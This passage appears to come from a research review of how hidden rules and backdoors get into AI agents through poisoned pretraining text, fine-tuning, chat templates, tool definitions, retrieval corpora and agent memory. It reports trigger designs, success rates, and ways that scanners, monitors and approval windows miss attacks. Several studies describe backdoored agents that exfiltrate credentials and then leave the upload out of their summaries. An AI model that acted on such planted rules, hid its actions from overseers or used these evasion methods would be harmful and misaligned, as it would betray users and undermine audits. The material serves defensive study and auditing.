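| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

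The headline success rate of about 92% is the share of requests for which the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by saying that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker only has to succeed once. In a single attempt, a request containing the file path led the agent to issue the command about half the time.

If every request with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, about 44% of the requests would have produced it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must cluster on certain requests. A tester with a fixed number of tries would therefore do better to use them on many different requests than to repeat a few.

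Some of the file path's large apparent advantage over the rare string may come from differences in the test requests. The requests with the file path were about setting up machines, and the example in the paper already asks for a remote set-up script. For the rare string, the researchers used jobs such as checking files and logs, and they excluded requests to download or install anything. Downloading and running a script fits a set-up request much better than it fits those jobs.

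Poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of trigger-free samples, and clean models never issued it, even with the trigger present. But the trigger-free requests were general command-line tasks and the rare-string jobs with the string removed, so they don't show whether a poisoned model would falsely activate on a set-up request that names another company's path.

The success rate rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. But they tested only three sizes, and the runs varied a lot. At 1.7 billion weights, the success rate with the file path ranged from 24% to 84%. They expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but couldn't afford to train one. Many commercial developers also add a phase of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how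 that would affect the rule.

The wording of the planted documents made a large difference. When they imitated conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command, the largest model reached only 3.2% for the file path. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine infrastructure fix. These documents are also harder to filter out, because they contain no suspicious-looking conversation.

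Surprisingly, clean fine-tuning made the model follow the rule more often. After pretraining, the largest model issued the command for an average of 30% of the file-path requests, and for as few as 1.3% in one run. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was 92%. The base model had learned the association but seldom acted on it because it had not yet learned the deployed agent's conversation format. An auditor who tested only the base model could easily have missed the rule. Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed it at either stage, because poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones.

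A poison rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents, two thousand times as many as Souly and colleagues used. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger, the agent still issued the command at least once for 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from one training run, and at such low rates, even a run with four times the success rate could have been luck. Hu and colleagues attribute an irregularity in these results to noise. Poisoning an agent with a few thousand web pages is evidently possible, but this experiment doesn't show that it works well.

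### Rules trained into tool use

A publisher who fine-tunes a model can get much higher success rates. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal, in which the publisher offers a model as a specialist for some field, such as medicine or video streaming. The trigger is one to five ordinary terms from that field, anywhere in the user's question. One trigger for a medical assistant was "memory" with "care", and one for a streaming assistant combined the names of a broadcasting program, a platform and a transmission protocol. When all the terms are present, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker in what appears to be a search request.

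According to Zhang and Pei, longer combinations cause fewer false activations. Any question about caring for a parent with memory loss activates the two-word trigger, even if the attacker has no interest in the person asking. Adding a third term narrows the group of people who activate it. The terms must still occur together in real questions, or the intended victims would never activate the rule, so an auditor doesn't have to search all 166 million combinations of three subjects. A few thousand real questions from streamers would probably include the three-word trigger, but an auditor who replayed them would still have to notice the extra tool call.

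Filtering the user's questions would not fully block the trigger either, because the attacker's server can put the terms into the search results it returns. The agent repeats the terms in its answer, and they activate the rule again on the next turn, even if the user has changed the subject.

Pallakonda and colleagues used a date as the trigger. They made two versions of each of about 9,000 software-engineering conversations, one dated before 2026 and one dated 2026 with an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on both versions, made the upload in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of the others. In 95–97% of cases, they made it alongside the tool call the user had asked for.

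In the main test, none of the trained models' replies mentioned the upload. The untouched base model, shown the same upload in its own history, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. The researchers trained this silence unintentionally by inserting the upload without changing the reply that followed, so the models learned from replies that didn't mention it. Reading an agent's summary of its work is therefore a poor audit. A tester would have to read the tool calls and also set the test system's clock forward, which takes almost no effort but which a tester has to think of doing.

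In 161 further training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable rule, which they defined as at least 90% success, and most of the successful runs had about 1,000 or more. As in the work of Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Clean examples kept the rule tied to its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 models with a working rule made the upload in at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When there were fewer, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who uses too few clean examples may therefore produce a model that reveals the rule in ordinary use.

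### Three methods that caught the date trigger

Pallakonda and colleagues then tried to catch their own models, and three methods worked.

A runtime monitor checks each tool call before the harness runs it. A small classifier rates the call, and if the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The recommended version caught every malicious call in the test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. The monitor needs no access to the weights and would work the same way if the rule sat in a document or in memory. But every malicious call in the test was the same upload of credentials, which looks dangerous in itself, so the monitor might well miss a call that looks ordinary, such as an order to Halden.

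The researchers could also make the hidden behaviour appear without the trigger by raising the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. At a temperature of 1.2, one version of the smaller model made the upload in 1.28% of requests without the trigger. At that rate, an auditor needs about 230 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Some additional reinforcement learning by the attacker lowered the rate to 0.66%, which raises the number of requests to about 450. Both take far less effort than searching for the trigger. This method works only if the auditor can set the temperature and recognise the upload as malicious, which was easy here because the upload was always the same.

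A static weight audit also worked. It compares the suspect model's weights with those of a harmless model that the auditor trains from the same base with the same recipe. Pallakonda and colleagues consider this feasible for a site that distributes models but not for ordinary users. Scores on alignment benchmarks did not separate the poisoned models from the harmless ones.

### How long a trained rule lasts

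A rule in the weights is present in every copy of the file. If a firm runs the purchasing model in twenty offices, all twenty have the Halden rule. Starting a new session or wiping the agent's memory doesn't remove the rule, because neither changes the weights. Changing the harness doesn't remove it either, and Syros and colleagues tested theirs in three coding harnesses. But a new harness may not supply the trigger. For instance, the models with the date trigger would have nothing to react to in a harness that never gives them the date.

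Further training can weaken a rule. Zhan and colleagues tested coding models in which a certain comment in the code made the agent send a file of passwords to an outside server. The attack initially succeeded 100% of the time. They then trained the models on clean data, as a company unaware of the trigger would. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning afterwards left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so one percentage point is one trial.

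Clean fine-tuning therefore weakened the rule in Zhan and colleagues' experiment but strengthened it in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The most likely reason is that Zhan and colleagues' models could already act as agents, so more examples of normal behaviour could only pull them away from the rule. Hu and colleagues' models had to learn the agent's format first.

An attacker can also prepare a model so that the hidden rule is more likely to survive the buyer's training. When Zhan and colleagues refined the rule for this purpose before release, the attack on their 7-billion-weight model still succeeded 74% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Their largest model solved only 5.3% of a set of benchmark tasks after the refinement, compared with 33.7% for the untampered version, and a buyer who compared the two would surely have questioned the difference.

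A defender can try to remove a rule without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second rule on top of the unknown one and then trained the model to ignore the second rule, hoping this would also remove the unknown rule. Planting the second rule alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger set off the defender's planted behaviour. After the unlearning step, the original rule worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases. Traces of the trigger remained in the model's internal signals even when its behaviour was back to normal.

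This is a good result, and it means that replacing the model is not the only remedy that can work. But Huang and colleagues knew the original trigger and could check whether it still worked. A firm that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether its model is one of the 35 or one of the 5. Huang and colleagues also tested only one model, which had 8 billion weights. Rules planted together in groups of up to four were harder to erase in the first step.

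Replacing the model works only if the new copy is clean. If the rule came in a separately loaded adapter, removing the adapter is enough. If a company added the rule while fine-tuning an open model, the firm can go back to the original. But if the rule came from poisoned web text, the developer's own release contains it, as do all later versions built on the same pretraining, so a file can match the developer's digital fingerprint and still contain the rule. The firm then needs a different model, or one that the developer has retrained without the poisoned documents. In every case, the firm should replace the whole package, because an old chat template could also contain a rule.

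### Laboratory models and released ones

All these success rates come from models in which researchers had planted a rule, so they show what is possible. Matsuoka grades evidence by how close it comes to a real incident and puts such demonstrations in a separate class from observations of released models. We cannot infer from a 99.6% success rate how many of the models on a public site contain a rule, or whether any particular one does.

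The planted behaviours are also simpler than many an attacker might want. Researchers tend to choose a fixed command or upload so that a program can count successes without error. Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown whether poisoned web text could teach an agent to adapt its command to the situation, or to slip a subtle flaw into each program it edits. The Halden rule would need some such judgement, since the agent has to recognise a large order and find a plausible reason for its choice. The largest model in these experiments on agents had 30 billion weights, and many released models are far larger.

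False-activation rates are also hard to extrapolate to deployed systems. Zhan and colleagues saw no false activations in 100 trials, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, an agent handling a million requests a day would misbehave about 30,000 times a day without the trigger, and somebody would probably notice, whereas a rate of one in a million could go unnoticed for years.

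Researchers can also compare a poisoned model with a clean version, which an auditor of a released model usually doesn't have. Hu and colleagues could attribute the hidden command to the poisoned documents because they had trained the same models without those documents and never saw it. An auditor who finds that a purchasing model prefers one supplier for large orders has to consider that the preference may just come from many good reviews in the training data.

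## Experiments with system prompts, chat templates and tool definitions

The system prompt, the chat template and the tool definitions are in place before the user types anything. An auditor can find a rule in any of them by reading the text, but the right file can be hard to get and the relevant line can be easy to miss.

### Why models follow this text and users seldom see it

Developers train models to prioritize system-level instructions over the user's, because operators need to control their own products. A model that follows a line planted at this level is therefore doing what its training rewarded, and Fogel and colleagues point out that the planted line exploits no weakness in the model.

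Tool definitions influence a model because they are all it has to go on when it chooses a tool. According to *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model can't check a tool's description against the program behind it and generally accepts the description as given. The harness also copies the definitions into the model's input on every turn. The model can't distinguish them from a system prompt there, according to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026).

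Operators typically hide their system prompts, which may contain confidential business logic (*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, 2026). The chat template often sits inside a large binary file that people run without inspecting. Users usually see a tool's definition only once, when they approve the tool, and even then the approval window may show only its name.

### Planted instructions in system prompts

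In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) tested four ways of corrupting a system prompt on several kinds of task and model. The bluntest method worked on all of them. Misleading examples worked well when the task was to compare numbers, and their effect grew over a longer session. Faulty chains of reasoning worked better on complex tasks with no obvious sequence of steps. An auditor who searches a prompt for suspicious commands could easily miss the examples and the reasoning, since neither has to contain a command.

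This kind of poisoning affects every later conversation, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of revealing it. Testing is much less likely to reveal poisoning that takes effect only when a trigger is present. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes a system prompt that contains a planted instruction and a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples, with a writing style as the trigger. In that scenario, neither the users nor the company deploying the model can read the system prompt.

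An outsider can try to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the model's answers to one or more questions. The result may be an exact copy or only a text with the same meaning. Someone who works out the gist of the prompt from ordinary answers might learn the spending limit and the tone of voice, but would learn nothing about the Halden rule unless one of the questions involved a large order. An exact copy would include the rule, but without the original, the outsider can't be sure that the copy is complete.

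### A rule in the chat template

Fogel and colleagues took ordinary downloadable models and changed only the template. Their altered template checks the user's latest message for a certain phrase. If the phrase is there, the template adds an instruction at the top of the model's input, above the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original template. The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that may run to hundreds.

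The experiment covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the template clean or altered and the trigger present or absent. The planted instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Accuracy averaged 90% with the clean template and no trigger, and 15% with the altered template and the trigger. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average.

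In another test, the planted instruction was to include a certain web address in the answer. Models included it in about 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible and about 70% when it had to be encoded. They never included it unless both the altered template and the trigger were present.

Accuracy under the trigger varied widely between models. One model with 4 billion weights answered 68% of the questions correctly, while one with 70 billion answered 0.2% correctly. In the Llama and Gemma families, accuracy under the trigger fell steadily as the models got larger. Fogel and colleagues think that models that are better at following instructions also follow planted ones more faithfully, though they haven't established the cause. If they are right, a firm that upgrades to a more capable model may make an existing planted rule more dangerous.

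They also ran three of the models on four inference engines, which are programs that load and run model files. Accuracy under the trigger stayed below 10% in all twelve combinations. This is unsurprising, because each engine runs the template before it runs the model.

The results also apply partly to system prompts, because the added instruction reaches the model as system-level text. However, a template is code and tests for the trigger exactly, so the model only has to follow an unconditional instruction. If the Halden rule is a line in the system prompt, the model itself must detect when an order exceeds €10,000, and it may sometimes miss one or apply the rule to a smaller order.

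### Altered templates in agents

Fogel and colleagues then put altered templates into two widely used agents. A shopping agent sent the buyer's (invented) card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that reached a payment form, but not in the three other runs. The payment form was the trigger, so nobody had to insert one. A coding agent added an outside script to a web application when the developer used a common phrase, but didn't add it in five runs without the phrase.

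The experiments also used two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents do office tasks such as banking and booking travel, and the attacker wanted the agent to do a different task. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker wanted the agent to use a particular tool. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template without trigger |
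|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 83.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 33.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 15.8% | 7.0% |

On AgentDojo, the attacker succeeded in at most 0.8% of runs without the trigger. On Agent Security Bench, the trigger made much less difference for two of the three models. GPT-OSS-20B often picked the attacker's tool without the trigger, and Qwen3-8B rarely picked it even with the trigger. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low rates to the way it reasons before acting. In many AgentDojo runs where the attack failed, the model worked on the user's task and ignored the planted instruction. In others, it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning.

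Both benchmarks include defences against prompt injection, which mostly mark or fence off text from outside sources. These hardly helped, because the planted instruction doesn't arrive as outside text. One defence did reduce the attacker's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it stopped the agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks.

### Auditing the template

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for malware, unsafe loading code and other known problems. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models and published a screenshot showing that the completed scan of one gave no warning. They don't blame any one scanner, because none of them is designed to read templates. Hugging Face decided in June 2025 that the issue was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they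 download.

A chat template is text, separate from the model's weights, so a static weight audit can't detect a change to it. A black-box test may also miss the change, even with the right trigger, if the auditor's software builds the model's input with its own template instead of the altered one. A buyer might still assume that an audit of the model includes the template, because the template often arrives inside the model file.

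Comparing the digital fingerprint of the whole file with that of a trusted file will reveal changes to the template. But the developer typically has no fingerprint for the many compressed files that volunteers have repackaged.

Comparing the templates alone is easier. Fogel and colleagues released a small program that extracts the templates from two files, compares their hashes (short fingerprints that change if any character changes) and displays the lines that differ. It would expose the added lines, but it would also flag the legitimate changes that many firms make, for example to build in their own system prompt.

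A scanner could instead look for code that searches the user's message for particular words and then adds a system-level instruction. It would have flagged the two altered models that Fogel and colleagues used with agents. But an attacker who expects the scanner can disguise the trigger or scatter the code.

A firm could also check at run time by building each input a second time with a trusted template and comparing the two texts. If the template had been altered in this way, the texts would differ the first time the trigger occurred, before the model had read the instruction. Replacing the template is simpler still. The engine in the shopping demonstration could load a template from a separate file, so a firm using it can supply a reviewed copy and ignore the one that came with the model.

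Templates can also protect a system. Fogel and colleagues wrote versions that remove fake role markers from users' messages and label those messages as untrusted, then tested them on seven models with 100 malicious requests each. On average, the models refused 61% of the requests without extra protection, 69% with the protective template, 67% with a safety-minded system prompt and 73% with both. They refused almost none of the harmless questions. The benefit varied by model, and the Llama model refused fewer malicious requests with both measures than with either alone. These templates protect against hostile users but not against a malicious distributor. They also give firms another good reason to alter templates, which adds to the false alarms when an auditor compares them.

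### Asking the model about its instructions

An auditor might ask an assistant whether it has hidden instructions. If the instruction was planted in the chat template, the model can truthfully answer no, because the template adds the instruction to the model's input only when the trigger is present. Attempts to extract the system prompt will miss the instruction for the same reason, unless they happen to contain the trigger. An instruction in the system prompt itself is always in the input, so the auditor has a chance of extracting it.

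Even when the instruction is present, the model may not mention it. The coding agent explained its improvements to the web application but didn't mention the script it had added. In every AgentDojo run where the attack succeeded, however, Qwen3-8B's written reasoning acknowledged the planted instruction and gave it priority. An auditor who could read that reasoning would have found the instruction, but only in a run that contained the trigger.

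### Tool definitions that affect other tools

The harness puts the definitions of all connected tools into the same input. Suppose the purchasing assistant has a currency converter whose description says that orders above €10,000 go through Halden. The model may follow this when it uses the firm's own ordering tool, even if it never converts currency. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such "global rules", by which one tool's description governs the use of others. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, *MCPTox*, in which poisoned descriptions had high success rates without the model running the poisoned tool. An investigator who started from the log of tool calls would look at the ordering tool and find nothing wrong with it.

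Zhao and colleagues tested a tool falsely described as a security check that had to run after every other tool. Across ten combinations of model and harness, with 15 trials each, it succeeded 89% of the time on average. With GPT-4o, it succeeded every time in one harness and never in Cursor, a coding program. When the researchers gave the first harness Cursor's system prompt, the tool succeeded in only one of 15 trials. The prompt doesn't protect every model, though, because three other models in Cursor followed the false description almost every time.

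These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave differently. The comparison still shows that an auditor has to test tool definitions together with the firm's actual system prompt.

### Definitions that change after approval

A tool's provider can get a harmless definition approved and then change it later. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Wang and colleagues mention an example from the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a tool that offered a fact of the day changed into one that sent the user's chat history to an attacker's phone number.

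Many tools update automatically, so their code can change without a break-in. Zhao and colleagues explain that set-up instructions often make the harness fetch the newest version of a tool each time it starts. A firm that carefully reads the code in March may therefore be running different code in April. The Model Context Protocol lets a server (the program that provides the tools) announce that its tools have changed, but Rashidi notes that the announcement only prompts the harness to fetch the new list. The protocol does not require the harness to ask the user again.

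In September 2026, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee examined what eight products do when an approved tool starts to accept more kinds of input (*SchemaCaps*, 2026). They ran four themselves and relied on source code or documentation for the rest. Six of the products didn't ask for a new approval, and they couldn't determine what the other two do. Visual Studio Code, for instance, links the approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid unless the name changes. One developer kit has an option to report changed definitions, but it is off by default.

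### How well scanners find poisoned tools

Zhao and colleagues also generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and ran two popular scanners on them. The scanner mcp-scan, which mainly checks tool descriptions, flagged four of the 120, all with poisoned descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read a server's code and settings, did much better on malicious code and caught all ten servers that ran such code at start-up. But it flagged only four of the ten with poisoned tool definitions.

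Each AI-Infra-Guard scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, and the results varied. mcp-scan has to start the server to read the descriptions, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. All 120 servers were malicious, so the test can't measure either scanner's false-positive rate.

Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, tested five detectors on tool descriptions written to make a model choose the attacker's tool over a similar one, and detection depended heavily on wording. Three dedicated scanners flagged every description that contained a conspicuous tag marking it as important. When the descriptions used blunt commands without the tag, the same scanners flagged at most 2%, while a detector based on a language model flagged 85%. None of the five flagged more than 4.25% of descriptions that read like ordinary product text, although those descriptions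 worked on models in most trials.

People did no better when Dai and colleagues asked them to rank descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). The ordinary-sounding malicious descriptions had an average rank of 4.00, and the genuine ones 4.03.

These descriptions only had to make a tool sound attractive. A Halden rule has to mention the supplier and the sum, which a reader might notice, but it doesn't need alarming words. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) reports that most security tools for the protocol rely on predefined attack patterns. A sentence about preferred suppliers probably matches none of them.

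A tool scanner also covers only tool servers. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compared several detectors with a Cisco scanner that reads a server's list of tools before the agent runs. The comparison had to leave out 2,068 test sessions in which the malicious text came from files, web pages, memory, retrieved documents or the user, because the scanner had no server to inspect. A clean result from such a scanner is not evidence that those other sources are safe.

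### When the reviewer sees a different text

Reviewing a tool definition helps only if the reviewer sees the same text that the model receives. Rashidi tested eight ways of placing malicious text in tool definitions and related messages. All eight reached the model's input, and four passed a filter that searches for suspicious strings. Only one got past both the filter and the human reviewer. It used characters that ordinary software doesn't display, so the text reached the model intact but didn't appear in the approval window.

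Rashidi got the same results with three independently written server libraries. The experiment shows which text arrives, but not whether a model would obey it. Rashidi proposes that approval windows show exactly what the model receives. An auditor can get closer to seeing this by recording the input the harness actually sends and converting invisible characters into visible codes.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also points out that showing users hidden text doesn't ensure that they will understand or reject it. Someone who has just approved thirty tools may not read the thirty-first description closely, even if every character is visible.

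### What pinning and hashing catch

Pinning means keeping a component at an approved version. A harness can store a hash of each tool definition and ask for approval again when the hash changes, or a firm can install a fixed version of a tool and turn off automatic updates. The same approach works for system prompts and chat templates. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the protocol doesn't require pinning for tools. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the protocol's public registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions either, so an auditor can't look up earlier definitions there.

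The coverage depends on what exactly the firm holds fixed.

| What changes | Hash of the description | Hash of the whole definition | Fixed version of a local tool | Repeated test calls to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line about Halden is added to the description | Caught | Caught | Prevented | Missed |
| The tool accepts a new kind of input | Missed | Caught | Prevented | Usually missed |
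| The tool's code changes, but its definition doesn't | Missed | Missed | Prevented | Caught if a test call sets off the change |
| A provider changes a remote tool behind the same definition | Missed | Missed | Does not apply | Caught if a test call sets off the change |
| Nothing, because the rule was there at first approval | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An early version of mcp-scan hashed only the tool descriptions. Ameur and colleagues found that it gave no warning when a tool began to accept new inputs, and its makers later removed the hashing feature. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system already in use that admits only approved servers and named tools. Ameur and colleagues note that a list of names cannot detect changes to the tools' definitions, so another layer has to catch them.

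The main drawback of hashing whole definitions is the number of approval requests users get. Ameur and colleagues replayed 604 releases of 39 public tool packages from January 2025 to September 2026. Asking again after every change to an existing tool would have required 2,004 new approvals. That works out to about one request for every three updates to the official reference servers, but about eight per update for popular third-party servers. People who get that many requests may well start approving them without reading.

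Ameur and colleagues propose asking for approval only when a change to a tool's inputs may have given it new powers, which reduces the number of requests from 2,004 to 645. But their rule ignores changes to descriptions, so it would accept a new line about Halden without asking. Of the 2,004 requests, 807 were for changes to a description or title alone. An auditor looking for hidden rules would need to read those descriptions and titles, or at least the lines that changed.

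Hashing a tool's definition cannot detect a change in the code behind it. *MalTool* describes malicious tools that keep the original interface and do their advertised job while also doing something harmful. If such a tool runs on the firm's own machine, the firm can pin and inspect its code, but if it runs on the provider's server, the firm can only observe what it does.

*ProbeID* (2026) tests tools by repeatedly sending them the same calls and comparing the results. Over several weeks, seven tools began to return different results, though every server still reported its original version number. Such a change can be harmless, as with one tool that reported current conditions, which naturally vary. In a simulated rug pull, these checks reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

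Like other black-box tests, these calls would miss a remote ordering tool that diverts only large orders, unless a test order was large enough.

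## Experiments with retrieval corpora and agent memory

The model receives the system prompt and tool definitions on every turn. It usually receives a stored document or saved note only when a search selects it, so a rule in a document or note can have a trigger that nobody designed.

### How a search supplies the trigger

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe how such a search typically works. An encoder, which is a separate model, turns every passage in the corpus into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and gives each passage a score:

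S(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), f(T))

Q is the question, T is a passage and f is the encoder. The function sim measures how close two vectors are, for instance by the cosine of the angle between them. The harness then copies the k highest-scoring passages into the model's input. Zou and colleagues normally used k = 5.

Suppose the Halden rule is a paragraph about large furniture orders in the procurement guidelines. A request for forty desk chairs retrieves the paragraph and puts it in the model's context, while a question about printer toner retrieves other paragraphs. The paragraph's subject is the trigger, so its author needs neither code nor a secret phrase.

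This kind of trigger is imprecise. The search compares meanings and doesn't check whether an order exceeds €10,000, so it may also return the paragraph for an order of two chairs, and the model then has to apply the condition itself. The search also returns the k best matches even when none is good, so in a small corpus the model may receive the paragraph with questions that have little to do with furniture.

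### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions for each of three collections, which held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, and picked a false answer to each question. For each question they planted five passages, about 0.0002% of the smallest collection. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the chosen false answer 97%, 99% and 91% of the time, respectively.

A planted passage has to rank high enough to reach the model and then mislead it. In the smallest collection, the system always retrieved passages that only repeated the question, but they produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Passages that contained only the false claim filled about half of the five retrieval places and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Passages that combined the question with the claim produced it 97% of the time.

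An auditor could search a corpus for passages that repeat likely questions word for word. This would catch passages that combine a question with the claim but miss those with only the claim, which still succeeded 57% to 100% of the time, depending on the collection. A scanner for hidden commands would also miss the claim-only passages, because they contain no commands. Zou and colleagues also tried rewording the questions and filtering out unnatural text, and found both defences insufficient.

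The number of planted passages matters because five were enough to fill every place for retrieved text in the model's input. When the system retrieved more than five, the input included genuine passages too, and the attack's success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues more generally that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. The paper proposes another attack, CorruptRAG, which is meant to be more practical and can also affect related questions that the attacker didn't choose.

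In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) used an artificial trigger instead. They computed a short sequence of tokens that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the vector space, next to the planted records. Requests without the sequence hardly ever retrieve those records. The researchers planted 20 records among 23,000 (0.09%) for a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 (0.04%) for a question-answering agent, and 2 among about 700 (0.3%) for an agent that handles health records. The abstract's figure of "under 0.1%" doesn't fit the health agent.

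On average, every retrieved example was planted in 81.2% of triggered tests. When that happened, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The final effect, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of triggered tests. The abstract's success rate of over 80% therefore matches only the retrieval result. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than 1% on average.

Even the 62.6% may be too high, because the measure probably counts many ordinary mistakes as successes. In one set-up of the question-answering agent, a rival attack scored 45.1% on the final effect, although it filled the retrieved examples in only 1.2% of tests and never produced the target action. Without any attack, that agent answered only about half of its questions correctly.

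The two attacks call for different audits. Asking a poisoned system enough real questions may turn up a false answer planted with PoisonedRAG, but no one would type AgentPoison's trigger by accident. The planted records contain that trigger, so reading the store could reveal it. Filtering out unnatural queries or rewording them did little to stop AgentPoison, which still succeeded in 47% to 62% of tests.

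### Retrieval attacks and defences since 2024

Chen and colleagues mention a defence that processes each retrieved passage separately and then combines the results, so that one poisoned passage can't determine the answer. This defence fails when every retrieved passage is poisoned, which is usually the case in their attack. *RevPRAG* (2024) uses activation reading to look for signs of poisoning in the model's internal signals while it answers.

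Some newer systems extract relations from their documents, such as "Halden supplies the Berlin office", and store them in a graph. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that plant text to change these relations. An auditor therefore has to inspect the graph as well as the documents. The survey also finds that most defences against poisoned retrieval deal with a single session or search.

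Today's models may be harder to mislead than the older PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, but a false supplier guideline can still look exactly like a true one.

### Notes that the assistant writes itself

Notes in memory are harder to trace than documents because the assistant's own software writes them, often during an unrelated task. If the purchasing assistant read a supplier's web page in March, its memory may contain a note in June that the user prefers Halden. The note is worded as a fact about the user and doesn't mention the web page.

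*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker only asks the agent questions and doesn't need a web page. The questions include extra reasoning steps that lead the agent to connect one subject with another, and the agent saves the result as a record. The attacker then gradually shortens the added text. If several users share the memory, an auditor may find only an ordinary-looking question and a record in the agent's own words.

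Some agents save records of tasks that went well and imitate them later. *MemoryGraft* (2025) exploits this by using harmless-looking files, such as a software project's README, to plant fake records of success that contain unsafe procedures. The agent then copies these procedures when it meets a similar task, without needing a special cue. The effect lasts until someone purges the memory.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a systematic study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies four routes by which content becomes a stored record, called write channels. It also identifies nine weaknesses in models, system prompts and agent design that make these channels exploitable, and six classes of attack. In tests on its benchmark, MPBench, agents that write and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit. Existing defences against prompt injection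 didn't cover these attacks. According to Lin and colleagues, MPBench also includes cases in which the record of a completed task becomes a reusable malicious procedure, so an auditor has to check saved skills as well as saved facts.

### From a poisoned document to an action

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step of sleeper memory poisoning on six models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They paired 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and program code, with false memories for the assistant to save. Of these memories, 500 concerned preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 concerned actions, such as where to upload files. The attack used a text that could be reused with any false memory, and counted as a success only if the saved note had the intended meaning.

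When the assistants wrote their own notes, they saved the false preferences and beliefs in 64% (Claude) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of cases. For actions, the range was 6.5% (Claude) to 97% (GPT-5.4). The rates were usually lower when a separate memory manager wrote the notes, because the false content first had to influence the assistant's answer and the manager then had to select it. A cruder attack, a fake user review in the document, succeeded less than 5% of the time with both GPT models, so an auditor who tried only that attack would have judged them safe.

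The researchers then opened new conversations without the document. When a memory manager chose the notes, requests on a related subject retrieved the false note at least 90% of the time. Unrelated requests retrieved it 3–8% of the time if it concerned a preference or belief, and 13–18% if it concerned an action. A vector search that always returned the five closest notes was much less selective, retrieving the false notes about actions in at least 98% of unrelated requests.

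Retrieval didn't guarantee that the assistant used the note. The end-to-end rate is the product of three rates:

P(attack succeeds) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

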